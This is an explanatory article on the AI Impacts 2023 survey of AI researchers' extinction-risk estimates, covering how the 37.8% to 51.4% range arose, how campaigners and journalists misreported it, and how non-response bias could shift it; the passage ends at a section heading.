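# The survey finding that 37.8% to 51.4% of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of human extinction

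## How the survey produced the range from 37.8% to 51.4%

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 researchers about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint published the following January, reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them put the probability of advanced AI causing human extinction, or something equally bad, at 10% or more.

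On four of the survey's questions, the share of those answering who gave a probability of 10% or more was 37.8% at the lowest and 51.4% at the highest. The other two results fell in between. The range is not an average or a margin of error around a single measured figure, and its midpoint of about 45% has no meaning of its own. It is also not an estimate of the risk of extinction, which the median respondent put at 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the other.

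The survey is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. For the 2023 round, the organisers looked for the email addresses of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They wrote to every address they found, and about 15% of the people they reached took part before the survey closed on 24 October. Most of the questionnaire dealt with matters other than extinction, such as when a machine would be able to fold laundry or write a bestselling novel. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, also called *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

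### Median, mean and ten-percent share

Suppose seven researchers give these probabilities for some catastrophe: 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, which is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 98 divided by 7, or 14%. The ten-percent share is the percentage of people who answered 10% or higher, which is three of the seven, or 43%.

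All of these describe the same seven answers correctly, but different changes affect them. If the most worried researcher moves from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 19% while the median and the ten-percent share stay the same. If the researcher at 10% slips to 9%, the median stays the same and the mean barely changes, but the ten-percent share drops from 43% to 29%. This is because the share counts every answer from 10% up equally, even one of 95%, and leaves out anything lower.

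Both 37.8% and 51.4% are shares of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Readers can easily mistake these shares for a measure of how large respondents think the danger is on average. The median and mean are better measures of that.

### The four questions

Every respondent who got far enough into the survey received the impact question. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. It then asked how "positive or negative" they expected its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them were "on balance good", a neutral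 outcome and "on balance bad". The 37.8% is the share of people who put at least 10% on "extremely bad".

Towards the end of the survey each respondent also received one of three direct questions. All three opened with "What probability do you put on" and ended in the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the period:

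- The general question gave the cause as "future AI advances" and set no time limit.
- The loss-of-control question gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also with no time limit.
- The 100-year question returned to "future AI advances" and added "within the next 100 years".

Respondents answered each direct question by typing in a number. They did not have to assume that HLMI would exist or divide 100% between extinction and better outcomes. The organisers excluded two answers that were below 0 or above 100.

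The survey software assigned the direct questions at random. About half of the respondents got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others. Each group is therefore a fair sample of all the respondents, so any gap between two groups' answers comes from either the questions or chance. The organisers designed the survey this way to look for framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. But these questions differ in both wording and content. The 100-year question covers less time than the general question, and the loss-of-control question covers fewer causes, so some difference in the answers would be reasonable even if the wording had no effect.

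Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the 100-year question because the rest received one of the other two versions, as Grace explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025). This design has confused readers, who may conclude that three quarters of respondents declined to answer. She reported that 97% of respondents answered the impact question and 95% answered one of the direct questions. Nearly everyone who answered the impact question therefore also answered a direct one, so the four results do not come from four separate groups of people.

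### What the answers came to

The medians and means in the table come from the organisers' results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The shares of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance come from the two versions of the paper. The head counts and sampling intervals are calculated from those figures.

| Question | People answering | Median | Mean | Ten-percent share | People at 10% or more | 95% sampling interval for the share |
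|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 37.8% | about 1,022 | 36% to 40% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | about 621 | 44% to 50% |
| Loss-of-control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% | about 340 | 48% to 55% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% | about 270 | 37% to 45% |

The top of the range, 51.4%, represents about 340 of 661 respondents. The bottom, 37.8%, represents about 1,022 of 2,704, a sample about four times as large.

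Pooling the direct questions gives 1,231 people (340 + 621 + 270) out of 2,637, or 46.7%. This is almost the same as the result for the general question alone, because the loss-of-control group was above that result and the 100-year group was below it by similar amounts.

The pooled figure of 47% is a fair summary of how this group answered the three versions of the question, but it is not a minimum for the broadest version. AI Impacts argues for reading the versions together because anyone who gives 5% to a catastrophe within a century, or to one that comes about through loss of control, should give at least 5% to a catastrophe from AI by any route at any time. The same reasoning at 10% would make the pooled 47% a minimum for the broadest version. This holds for a perfectly consistent person, but the organisers also put the broadest version directly to half of the respondents, and the share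 there was 47%, lower than on the narrower loss-of-control question.

On all four questions, the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers, as in the invented example. In the published results for the general question, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. The lower end of that range cannot be below zero, so the upper end must be at least 19%, and at least a quarter of the people who answered therefore gave a probability of 19% or higher. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter gave 29% or higher on the loss-of-control question. High answers were less common on the impact question, where one person in ten put 25% or more on the worst outcome.

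On the impact question, respondents gave an average probability of 23% to "extremely good", 29% to "on balance good", 21% to the neutral outcome, 18% to "on balance bad" and 9% to "extremely bad". The two good outcomes total 52%, and the two bad ones total 27%.

The choice of a 10% cut-off matters a good deal. On the impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, 37.8% gave it at least 10%, and about 10% gave it at least 25%. A writer could honestly report from the same answers that most researchers, over a third, or about one in ten see a real risk of disaster.

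### How much of this is chance

Results vary slightly from one sample to the next. The usual measure of this variation is a 95% interval, which for a share *p* among *n* people is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the loss-of-control question, √(0.514 × 0.486 / 661) is 0.0194. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 47.6% to 55.2%. Many more people answered the impact question, so its margin is only 1.8 points and its interval runs from 36.0% to 39.6%.

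Only the interval for the loss-of-control question comfortably includes 50%, and that result is as consistent with a little under half as with a little over. The interval for the general question ends at 49.7%, though its true upper limit might reach 50% because the published 47% is rounded, so "nearly half" is a fair description and "half" is a stretch. The intervals for the 100-year question, the impact question and the pooled figure (about 45% to 49%) all exclude 50%. These intervals account only for chance variation in who was sampled. They treat the respondents as a random sample of AI researchers, which may or may not be accurate.

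The same arithmetic can test the gaps between the direct questions. The loss-of-control share is 10 points above the 100-year share, with an interval of roughly 5 to 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the choice of question clearly affected the answers. The loss-of-control share is only 4.4 points above the general share, with an interval from just below zero to about 9, so chance could explain that whole gap. The difference in means is stronger evidence (19.4% against 16.2%, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors), and the 2022 survey found the same ordering, so the loss-of-control wording probably does draw higher answers. But chance may have raised the top of the range somewhat, as it usually does with the highest of several noisy results.

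### "At least 10%" or "greater than 10%"

People tend to give round numbers such as 10% when they estimate probabilities, so it matters whether the count includes those who answered exactly 10%. The preprint's abstract uses the phrase "at least", but in the body of the paper Grace and colleagues wrote that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. Their caption to the chart of the same results uses "10% or higher".

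The median shows that the 51.4% figure must include people who answered exactly 10%, not only those who answered higher. The loss-of-control question received 661 answers, with a median of 10%. The median is the 331st answer in order, so at most 330 people (49.9%) can have answered above 10%. The 51.4% figure represents 340 people, so at least ten of them, and probably many more, answered exactly 10%.

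More than half of this group therefore put the risk at 10% or higher, but no more than half put it above 10%. The median for the other three questions is 5%, which fits either cutoff, but the chart uses "10% or higher" for all four.

The slip remains in the peer-reviewed journal version, where Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in the passage on the direct questions but "at least" in the abstract and the discussion. The journal abstract does improve on the preprint's by rounding the range to "between 38% and 51%", since samples of this size could not support the decimal place. It also opens the sentence with "Depending on how we asked", which explains why there are two numbers. The January 2024 preprint abstract gave no such explanation.

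## How the result came to be reported as "half of AI scientists"

Months before the 2023 survey, speakers and columnists were telling audiences that half of AI researchers feared extinction. They were relying on the previous survey, which AI Impacts ran from June to August 2022. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 responded, some only in part (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

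### Two results near one half

In 2022, 48% of respondents to the impact question put at least a 10% chance on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Far fewer people, 162, answered the loss-of-control question. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them gave 10% or more. In a group that small, chance alone could move a share of one half to anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

The loss-of-control question was one of two new questions that year that mention extinction explicitly. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that she added them because the levels of badness in the impact question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". The other new question, the general one, drew 149 answers with a median of 5%, so at most 74 people, just under half, can have answered above 5%.

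Grace noticed straight away that the median answer was higher for one route to extinction than for extinction from AI by any route. She suggested that this odd result might be due to chance in who got which question, since the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so a few different respondents can move the median from 5% to 10% or back.

A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome on the impact question a 0% chance. The campaigners and columnists who repeated the "half" figure did not mention this.

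### From a talk to *Time* magazine

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin did the most to spread the claim. They co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of social media and AI. Spark in the Silence's *The A.I. Dilemma* dates their talk of that name to 9 March 2023. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris tells the audience that "50% of AI researchers" put the risk that people will "go extinct from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. He then asks whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers said there was a 10% chance of everyone going down.

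The words "inability to control" show which result Harris was using. He had the threshold and the cause right, but he left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and presented half of 162 respondents as half of all AI researchers. The Center for Humane Technology repeated the claim on its website on 24 March, as the first takeaway in *The AI Dilemma* (2023), and did not mention a survey there. By 11 May the talk had over 1.6 million views on YouTube, according to the Center's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023).

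Also on 24 March, the *New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the two men and the historian Yuval Noah Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). It restored the disempowerment clause and used the phrase "half of those surveyed", both of which are improvements. But it attributed the answer to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Only 162 people had answered that question, and respondents qualified by publishing a conference paper, regardless of employer. The essay also replaced loss of control with "future A.I. systems" in general, which is close to the general question, on which fewer than half had answered 10% or more.

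The NBC presenter Lester Holt was more careful when he interviewed Harris and Raskin that month. In the transcript posted as *Video Link*, he tells viewers that "nearly half" of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which almost exactly matches the 48% from the impact question. Raskin then made the plane comparison, with "50% of the engineers", so the same comparison now illustrated two different results.

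The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the claim in *Time* on 25 April. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers thought had at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He wrote twice that half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds of "causing human extinction", linking to the 2022 results both times. He did not name the question or the cause, or mention outcomes short of extinction.

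Retellings of the talk were even looser. The headline of BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* left out the 10% and stated that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Taken literally, this understates the result, since three quarters of respondents to the impact question gave the worst outcome a chance above zero. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) described the researchers as people Harris and Raskin "spoke to", though another organisation had surveyed them.

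### The 2023 range gives the claim a second life

The January 2024 preprint appeared to confirm the old claim with a sample almost four times as large, because about half of respondents (51.4%) again gave at least a 10% chance on the loss-of-control question. But on the impact question, the share giving at least 10% to the worst outcome fell from 48% to 37.8%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%.

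Chance probably doesn't explain the ten-point drop. Even if only 500 of the 738 respondents answered the impact question in 2022, the drop would be more than four standard errors. But it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became less worried, because the organisers also widened the pool from two publication venues to six. The median stayed at 5% throughout, so it didn't reflect the drop.

A reader who remembered "half" from 2023 would see 51.4% at the top of the preprint's range and think it confirmed the claim. The abstract doesn't show that the question that had produced the 48% figure now produced the bottom of the range, 37.8%.

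### The errors of January 2024

Many reporters led with the median of 5% instead of the range. In Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Maxwell Zeff wrote that a survey of leading AI scientists gave "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% was the median of the respondents' individual answers, not an estimate they had agreed on. Zeff also matched it to the wrong question, because loss of control was the only cause for which the median was 10%.

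Felton (2024), writing for the website IFLScience in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called the 5% a "mean prediction" on both the general and the 100-year questions. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. He did also quote the paper's figures for the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance. IT Brew (2024) made a similar mistake with "an average estimate of 5%", which most readers will take as the mean.

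The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* applied a figure for a subgroup to all respondents. It reported that 48% of participants "considered there to be a 5 per cent chance of extinction", or of other extremely bad outcomes. In the preprint, 48% is the share of "net optimists", the 68.3% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, who gave *at least* a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They make up about a third of all respondents (0.48 × 68.3% is 32.8%). Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5%, so the mistake made researchers look less worried than they were.

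Semafor used the right share, "nearly 58%", but reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. Without "at least", everyone in that majority seems to have answered 5%, when about two thirds of them had answered 10% or more. The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, kept the qualifier by including "or greater".

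### What campaigners use now

The 2022 figures are still in use. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The book's website has a page of expert opinion, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which opens with the 48% from 2022. Its wording is among the most faithful of any short version, because it keeps the threshold, the word "respondents" and the phrase "extremely bad", though it calls the respondents "attendees" of the conferences when they were authors. But when the book came out, the newer, lower figure from the same question had been public for 20 months.

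In *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, the campaign group PauseAI writes that AI researchers "on average" see a 14% chance of very bad outcomes, and asks whether readers would join a test flight at those odds. The 14% figure is the mean answer to the impact question in 2022, and the mean fell to 9% in 2023. The median was 5% in both years, so a typical respondent's estimate was well below 14%.

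The table shows which qualifiers each version kept. "Wider outcome" means that the writer or speaker mentioned an outcome besides extinction, and "respondents only" means that they did not extend the result to all researchers.

| Version | "At least" | Wider outcome | Respondents only | Question or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's talk, from The Singju Post | kept | dropped | dropped | kept |
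| Holt on NBC, from *Video Link* | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Harari and colleagues | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| Tegmark | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| BroBible, headline | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| The Independent | dropped | kept | kept, but the wrong group | kept |
| If Anyone Builds It | kept | kept | kept | kept |

Even the versions that kept every other detail mentioned only one question, so their readers would not learn that the result depended on which question the organisers asked.

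### Individual estimates are a different kind of evidence

In September 2026 a separate 10% estimate of extinction risk reached a far larger audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this alongside estimates from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

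Journalists picked the views of these named people because the people are prominent or the numbers are striking, so the examples cannot show how common such views are. The 10% is the lower limit of Hubinger's own estimate, but the survey uses it only as a cut-off for counting other people's answers. Hubinger was also talking about a single decade, while the shortest period in any of the survey's extinction questions is 100 years, so the share who gave at least 10% cannot show how many researchers agree with him.

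### What defenders and critics make of it

Grace's case for the survey does not depend on the exact percentage. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she wrote that people had often assumed or stated that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, which, if true, would be a strong reason for the public to relax. She argued that researchers' real uncertainty "disproves this viewpoint" and justifies a serious investigation, though she does not consider the forecasts highly reliable. She told *New Scientist*, in remarks that the *Washington Examiner* reprinted, that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity".

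Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, went further and called existential risk "a highly mainstream concern within the field". He wrote that anyone who presents it as fringe either has not done the homework or is lying. But he was stricter about the numbers than most campaigners. He recommended reporting a median of 5% to 10% and a mean of 9% to 19%, depending on the question, and thought "a one in ten chance of doom" was a little loose.

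Critics object to treating the answers as evidence about the danger itself. The technology site Warp News attacked the claim of "half" on 9 May 2023. It called the claim a "factoid", an invented or assumed statement presented as fact, in opening lines that appear in Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). The site also traced the claim to the end of 2022, before Harris's talk.

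After the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" and wanted funding for research to assess each risk properly. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He called the survey's emphasis "baseless speculation about human extinction" and said that such notions serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace replied that the subject deserved "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of everything else.

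Grace and Dietterich are largely arguing about different claims. Grace is refuting the idea that no researchers are worried, and a sizeable minority, well below half, is enough for that. Dietterich objects that the survey answers are guesses rather than a risk analysis, and his objection would stand even if 80% of researchers were worried.

A skewed sample would do more damage to Grace's argument, which depends on the respondents resembling the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also received an invitation but did not take part, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that people who do answer tend to be junior, or "keen to have their voices heard".

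## Whether the people who answered represent AI researchers

The range from 37.8% to 51.4% describes AI researchers in general only if those who answered hold much the same views as the far larger number who were invited but didn't answer. Otherwise, the result suffers from non-response bias. Nobody knows what the researchers who didn't answer think, but how the organisers recruited people gives some idea of how much the two groups' views are likely to differ.

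### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

The organisers started with about 21,800 names from the six venues. The table gives the later counts, taken from the journal version by Grace and colleagues.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Addresses that did not bounce | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
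| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

The 15% response rate is 2,778 respondents divided by 18,459 email addresses. It may be slightly too low, because some of the addresses may be old university accounts that still accept mail but that nobody reads.

Of the 15,681 people who did not respond, 15,189 (97%) never opened the survey, so they could not have quit because of a question about extinction. If their opinions kept them away, they must have reacted to the emails or to something they already knew about the survey.

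The organisers tried hard to get people to take the survey. According to the AI Impacts results page, they put the addresses in random order and offered the first 1,003 people $50 and the next 1,003 nothing. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. Respondents could take a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 came to nearly $190 an hour. Most recipients got an announcement on 10 October, the invitation on 15 October and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October.

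The $50 payment helps reduce non-response bias because people who don't care about the subject may still answer for the money. It can also skew the sample, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer.

The organisers described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They did include the names of some organisers, their affiliations (the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts) and links to the earlier surveys.

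Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would only have covered people who published at these six venues in 2022. Mitchell complained to Scientific American that the organisers had again left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers there tend to work on present harms such as discrimination, and they might well have answered differently. The survey also left out people in industry who do not publish.

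The choice of mainstream venues seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two venues in the 2022 survey, had very similar opinions to the full sample. But their table compares forecast dates for AI milestones, not answers about extinction.

### The mistaken "4%" response rate

One rebuttal of the "half of AI researchers" claim cites a 4% response rate. That figure comes from the 2022 survey, in which 162 of the 4,271 people contacted (3.8%) answered the loss-of-control question.

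The survey software showed that question to only some of the respondents, picked at random, so the others never had the chance to refuse it. In all, 738 people took the survey, a response rate of 17%. Counting only the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control question in 2023 would be the same mistake, and would give a "response rate" of 3.6% for that survey.

Random assignment widens the margin of error but does not bias the result. Refusals can bias it if people's opinions affect whether they respond, and a larger sample would not correct that bias.

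Only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023, so drop-outs could have distorted the 2022 results much more. A different survey of AI researchers, published by a team at University College London in 2025, did have a 4% response rate. Grace cites it as a comparison in the AI Impacts FAQ.

### The critics' case

The survey received no response from 85% of its sample. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The share for the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if every non-respondent would have given less than 10%, to 92%, if every non-respondent would have given 10% or more. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how non-respondents would have answered.

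Grace and colleagues defend the response rate as typical for a large expert survey. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. A commenter called "lilly" on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to the AI Impacts post, objected that other large surveys are very unlikely to pay respondents so well, and that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

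Comparing the response rate with those of other surveys doesn't really help either side, because a survey can be badly biased at a normal rate, or fine at a low one if people declined for reasons unrelated to their views. The critics' argument depends on whether worried researchers were keener to respond, and the critics have a few reasons to think they were.

Earlier rounds of the survey had drawn a lot of press attention, and anyone who knew AI Impacts or followed the links could guess that the survey would ask about extinction. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers who work on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part. Some of them wrote to her to check that their colleagues had been invited.

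Unworried researchers may also have declined on purpose, as Dietterich did after he read the questions. In the 2024 round, the organisers added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they were declining partly to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are, but these refusals would raise the share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance of extinction, as would keen participation by worried researchers.

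Grace's evidence against a large recognition effect comes from 2022, when she sent invitations with various combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment. A logo could also change who responded without changing the response rate, if it attracted some worried researchers and put off as many unworried ones.

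### Ties and funding

AI Impacts has ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the survey's funders. They thank dozens of people for help with the research, including Max Tegmark, who had made the "half" claim in *Time* in April 2023.

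Scientific American reported that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement had influenced how the organisers framed the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' work on AI, said that more people were reconsidering whether to let the movement "set the agenda for the AI industry". Grace answered that if the criticism is "that we are EAs, it's probably hard to head off". She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think".

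She also argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the organisers had little reason to please their funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money raised went to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing that bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it for the funders.

This is a good answer to a charge of rigging the results. The organisers also registered their analysis plan in advance and posted the anonymised responses, so outsiders can check the calculations. All this is a weaker answer to the complaint that people who already took extinction seriously chose the questions, but that complaint isn't about the sample. Ties to effective altruism could skew the sample only if recipients knew about them and this affected whether they responded.

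### What the organisers checked

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up public information about them. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the invited group as a whole, and people in Asia 84% as likely. (The preprint compares all four groups with the invited group as a whole. With so few people responding, the two comparisons differ by only a few points.)

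Mitchell was therefore right that senior people were less likely to answer, but those who did gave similar answers to other respondents. On the impact question, 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among those with 20 or more years in the field.

The other gaps do not seem to matter much either:

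- Respondents in industry and in academia had the same median, 5%, on the direct questions.
- Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Even if their ten-percent share were 20 points below men's, correcting for the missing women would lower the overall result by less than one point.
- People who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the direct questions, against 5% for those from Europe and North America. Too few people from Asia in the sample would make the overall result too low.

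This check can only rule out bias linked to the traits the organisers looked up. Two postdocs of the same age, in the same city and with the same number of citations can disagree about extinction, and their public profiles don't show which of them is worried.

Drop-outs and skipped questions could have biased the results only slightly. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and respondents could not continue without answering the impact question. Across the direct questions combined, 1,231 of 2,637 people gave at least a 10% chance. Even if all the other 141 respondents had given less, the share would fall only from 47% to 44%.

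The 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering could have had a larger effect. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given less than 10%, which is unlikely, the 47% would fall to 40%.

The organisers also asked how much thought respondents had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", defined in the survey as a particular interest. Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on existential risk from AI. If all of these people gave at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the 47% to 41%. Removing them all would overcorrect, since some people with a strong interest belong in the sample. Committed activists therefore cannot account for most of the result, although a milder interest in the subject could still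 have made some people more likely to respond.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought. Their median answer to the direct questions was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey because of it. Grace's conclusion that highly concerned people are not the reason the median is at least 5% seems right.

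The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance could be biased even if the median is not. A median of 5% is compatible with any share from zero to one half, and the share ranged from 37.8% to 47% on the three questions with that median. If worried researchers were over-represented, the share could be ten points too high without any change in the median.

### Two tables that contradict each other

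Comparing the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, grouped by how much they had already thought about the subject, would be more useful here than comparing medians. Grace and colleagues publish something close to this for the impact question, but the figures appear to contain an error.

In one table in the paper's appendix, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about it little. Another table gives the median probability of an extremely bad outcome as 5% in both groups. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, so at least one of the tables is wrong.

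The two tables are also inconsistent about extremely good outcomes. In the first, only 41% of those who had thought a lot gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, so their median must be 10% or less. The second table lists their median as 15%.

The percentages look more doubtful, because they are also inconsistent with the headline result. 71% of 1,113 plus 34% of 621 is about 1,001 people, and about 1,022 people in the whole sample gave at least a 10% chance. That leaves only about 21 people who did so among the roughly 970 other respondents, or 2%. Most of those respondents had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought, and 2% would make them implausibly less worried than both of the other groups.

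Grace and colleagues printed the same figures in the preprint, so comparing the two versions does not show which are right. Neither table is safe to quote until someone recalculates both from the anonymised responses. If 71% and 34% are right, people interested in the subject give much higher estimates, and a sample with too many of them would be badly skewed. The skew would probably be much smaller if the medians are right.

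### How much bias it would take

Let *r* be how many times as likely a researcher who gives at least a 10% chance is to respond, compared with one who gives less. If the true share of such researchers is *p*, their share among respondents is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). Setting this equal to the observed 47% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.53*r*)

If researchers who give at least a 10% chance of extinction were twice as likely to respond as the others (*r* = 2), a survey result of 47% would mean a true share of 31%. In a group of 100 researchers, those 31 would count as 62 against the other 69, and 62 out of 131 is 47%.

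The table applies the same formula to the bottom and top of the published range. The column for *r* = 0.67 is for the opposite bias, with less worried researchers 1.5 times as likely to respond.

| Question | *r* = 0.67 | No bias | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 48% | 37.8% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| General | 57% | 47% | 37% | 31% | 23% |
| Loss-of-control | 61% | 51.4% | 41% | 35% | 26% |

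Even modest nonresponse bias changes these results by much more than the sampling error of two to four percentage points. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others (*r* = 1.5), about 19% of them would have responded, compared with 13% of the others, and an outside observer would not notice the difference.

Commenters on the AI Impacts post disagreed mainly about how large *r* could be. Another commenter asked lilly to put a number on the bias. This commenter found a threefold difference implausible, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and said that even a twofold difference would surprise them. They considered an *r* of about 1.5 reasonable, so that an observed 40% "might really be 30% or 50%". Lilly replied, without giving a number, that nobody can rule the bias out at a 15% response rate.

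The figure of 1.5 comes from the demographic check, where the largest gaps in participation were about that size. It is a sensible starting point but not a measurement of *r*. The gap between worried and unworried researchers could be wider, because opinions about the future of AI are more obviously linked to a survey on that subject than where someone works is. But most people who ignored the emails probably did so for the same reason as Mitchell, who doesn't answer strangers asking for more work. Values of *r* between 1 and 2 seem the most believable, which would put the true share on the general question between 31% and 47%.

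Worried researchers would be rare only if the response bias were much larger than this. The true share on the general question would be 10% if *r* were about 8. In that case, about 71% of worried researchers would have responded, compared with 9% of the rest.

The organisers could estimate *r* by getting answers from people who would normally ignore the survey. Lilly suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that the organisers had tried $100 in 2022 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace still lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way to estimate the remaining bias.

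## What respondents meant by a 10% chance

A perfectly representative sample would show how many AI researchers answer 10% or more, but not what event they had in mind or how literally they took the number.

### Extinction, or something short of it

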